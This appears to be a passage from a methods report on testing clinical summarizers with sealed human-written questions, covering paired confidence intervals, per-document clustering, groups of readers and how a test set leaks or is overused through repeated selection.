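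Someone outside the training team should keep the questions sealed, and their documents out of training, until the developer has chosen a final version of each summarizer. The developer should make all earlier choices using a separate development set. In a study by Fox and colleagues, for example, a prompt found by automatic search gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original prompt on 47 sealed consultations.

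The experiment would compare summarizers trained on questions from a fixed list, a frozen generator or a co-trained generator. All should start from the same model and train on the same documents, with the same token cap, answerer, validator and number of questions per visit. The co-trained generator should start as a copy of the frozen one, so that the two differ only in the co-trained generator's updates. Because those updates take extra computation, the developer should also give one frozen-generator run enough additional training to match the co-trained run's total computation. An untrained summarizer would provide the baseline.

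The developer should compare the summaries' actual lengths as well as their length caps. Readers' preference for SummQ's summaries weakened when Wang and colleagues shortened them. In the final test, the answerer should be a model that took no part in training. People should also answer a sample of the questions, in case the summaries have become too dense to read.

### How precise the comparison can be

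Suppose the answerer tries the same 1,000 human questions on summaries from the frozen-generator and co-trained versions. On most questions, both summaries will succeed or both will fail. Let b be the number that only the frozen version's summaries answer and c the number that only the co-trained version's summaries answer. With n questions in total,

difference = (c − b) / n

standard error ≈ √(d / n), where d = (b + c) / n

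The approximation is good when the difference is small. If the two versions disagree on 200 of the 1,000 questions, or 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 2.8 points either way. If those 200 questions split 110 to 90 in favor of the co-trained version, the gain is 2 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, so it could easily be chance. If they split 120 to 80, the gain is 4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.8.

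Using the same questions for both versions narrows the interval around the difference in their scores considerably. If each version had a separate set of 1,000 questions and about 60% were answered correctly, that interval would be 4.3 points either way.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about one document usually aren't. If one summary drops the whole medication section, it may fail four questions at once. Let m be the number of questions per document and ρ the correlation between the differences on questions about the same document. The interval then widens by a factor of

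√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 1,000 questions with 20% disagreement, the 95% intervals are:

| Documents | Questions per document | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±2.8 | ±2.8 | ±2.8 |
| 200 | 5 | ±2.8 | ±3.3 | ±4.1 |
| 100 | 10 | ±2.8 | ±3.8 | ±5.3 |
| 50 | 20 | ±2.8 | ±4.7 | ±7.2 |

Using more documents with fewer questions each therefore gives a more precise result, though people then have to read more records. The developer doesn't need to know ρ in advance, because repeatedly resampling whole documents takes the clustering into account. Fox and colleagues calculated many of their intervals this way, by resampling whole consultations.

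A test of this size could miss effects as small as some of those reported for co-training, such as the gain of about a point in the coverage of research reports from Kim and colleagues' adapting critic. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 7,700 independent questions. If 200 of the 1,000 questions concern critical facts, the interval for those alone is wider, at 6.2 points either way for the same rate of disagreement. The developer could narrow it by collecting more questions about critical facts.

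These intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Two runs of the same method can differ by several points, as Yang and colleagues' repeat runs did, and adding test questions doesn't average out that difference. Each version needs several training runs, with results reported for every run.

### Few questions, particular readers and one use

Collecting questions from people takes many participants. Kucia and Gawlik got 165 usable questions from 89 students, and at that rate 1,000 questions would take about 540 people. Busy doctors may be harder to recruit than students.

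The questions also reflect the interests of whoever writes them. A pharmacist may ask mostly about doses, and a social worker about who will look after the patient at home. A summarizer that does well on the pharmacist's questions could fail the social worker's, so the developer should recruit from each group of readers and report the results for each group's questions separately. People sometimes ask vague questions. One of van Elburg and colleagues' examples, about the number of state parks in Virginia, has different answers for different years, so the person who finds the answers may have to accept more than one.

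A good set of questions loses its value once developers can prepare for it. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with systems that write reports from retrieved documents, using questions people had written without an LLM. When the researchers gave their own system those exact questions, the share its reports covered was 44% to 59% higher than the ordinary version's. When the system also filtered its sentences with the LLM judge's own prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. Yet when the researchers read two reports on one topic, they couldn't agree whether the one written with this inside knowledge contained more relevant facts than the ordinary one.

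Even if no questions leak, a developer who tests 20 summarizers on the same sealed set and keeps the best will favor whichever one happens to suit those questions. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run submitted systems on hidden tests, which keeps the questions secret but doesn't prevent repeated selection. A developer could instead divide 1,000 questions into four batches of 250 and retire each batch after one use. Results from a single batch would be less precise, with an interval of at least 5.5 points either way at 20% disagreement.
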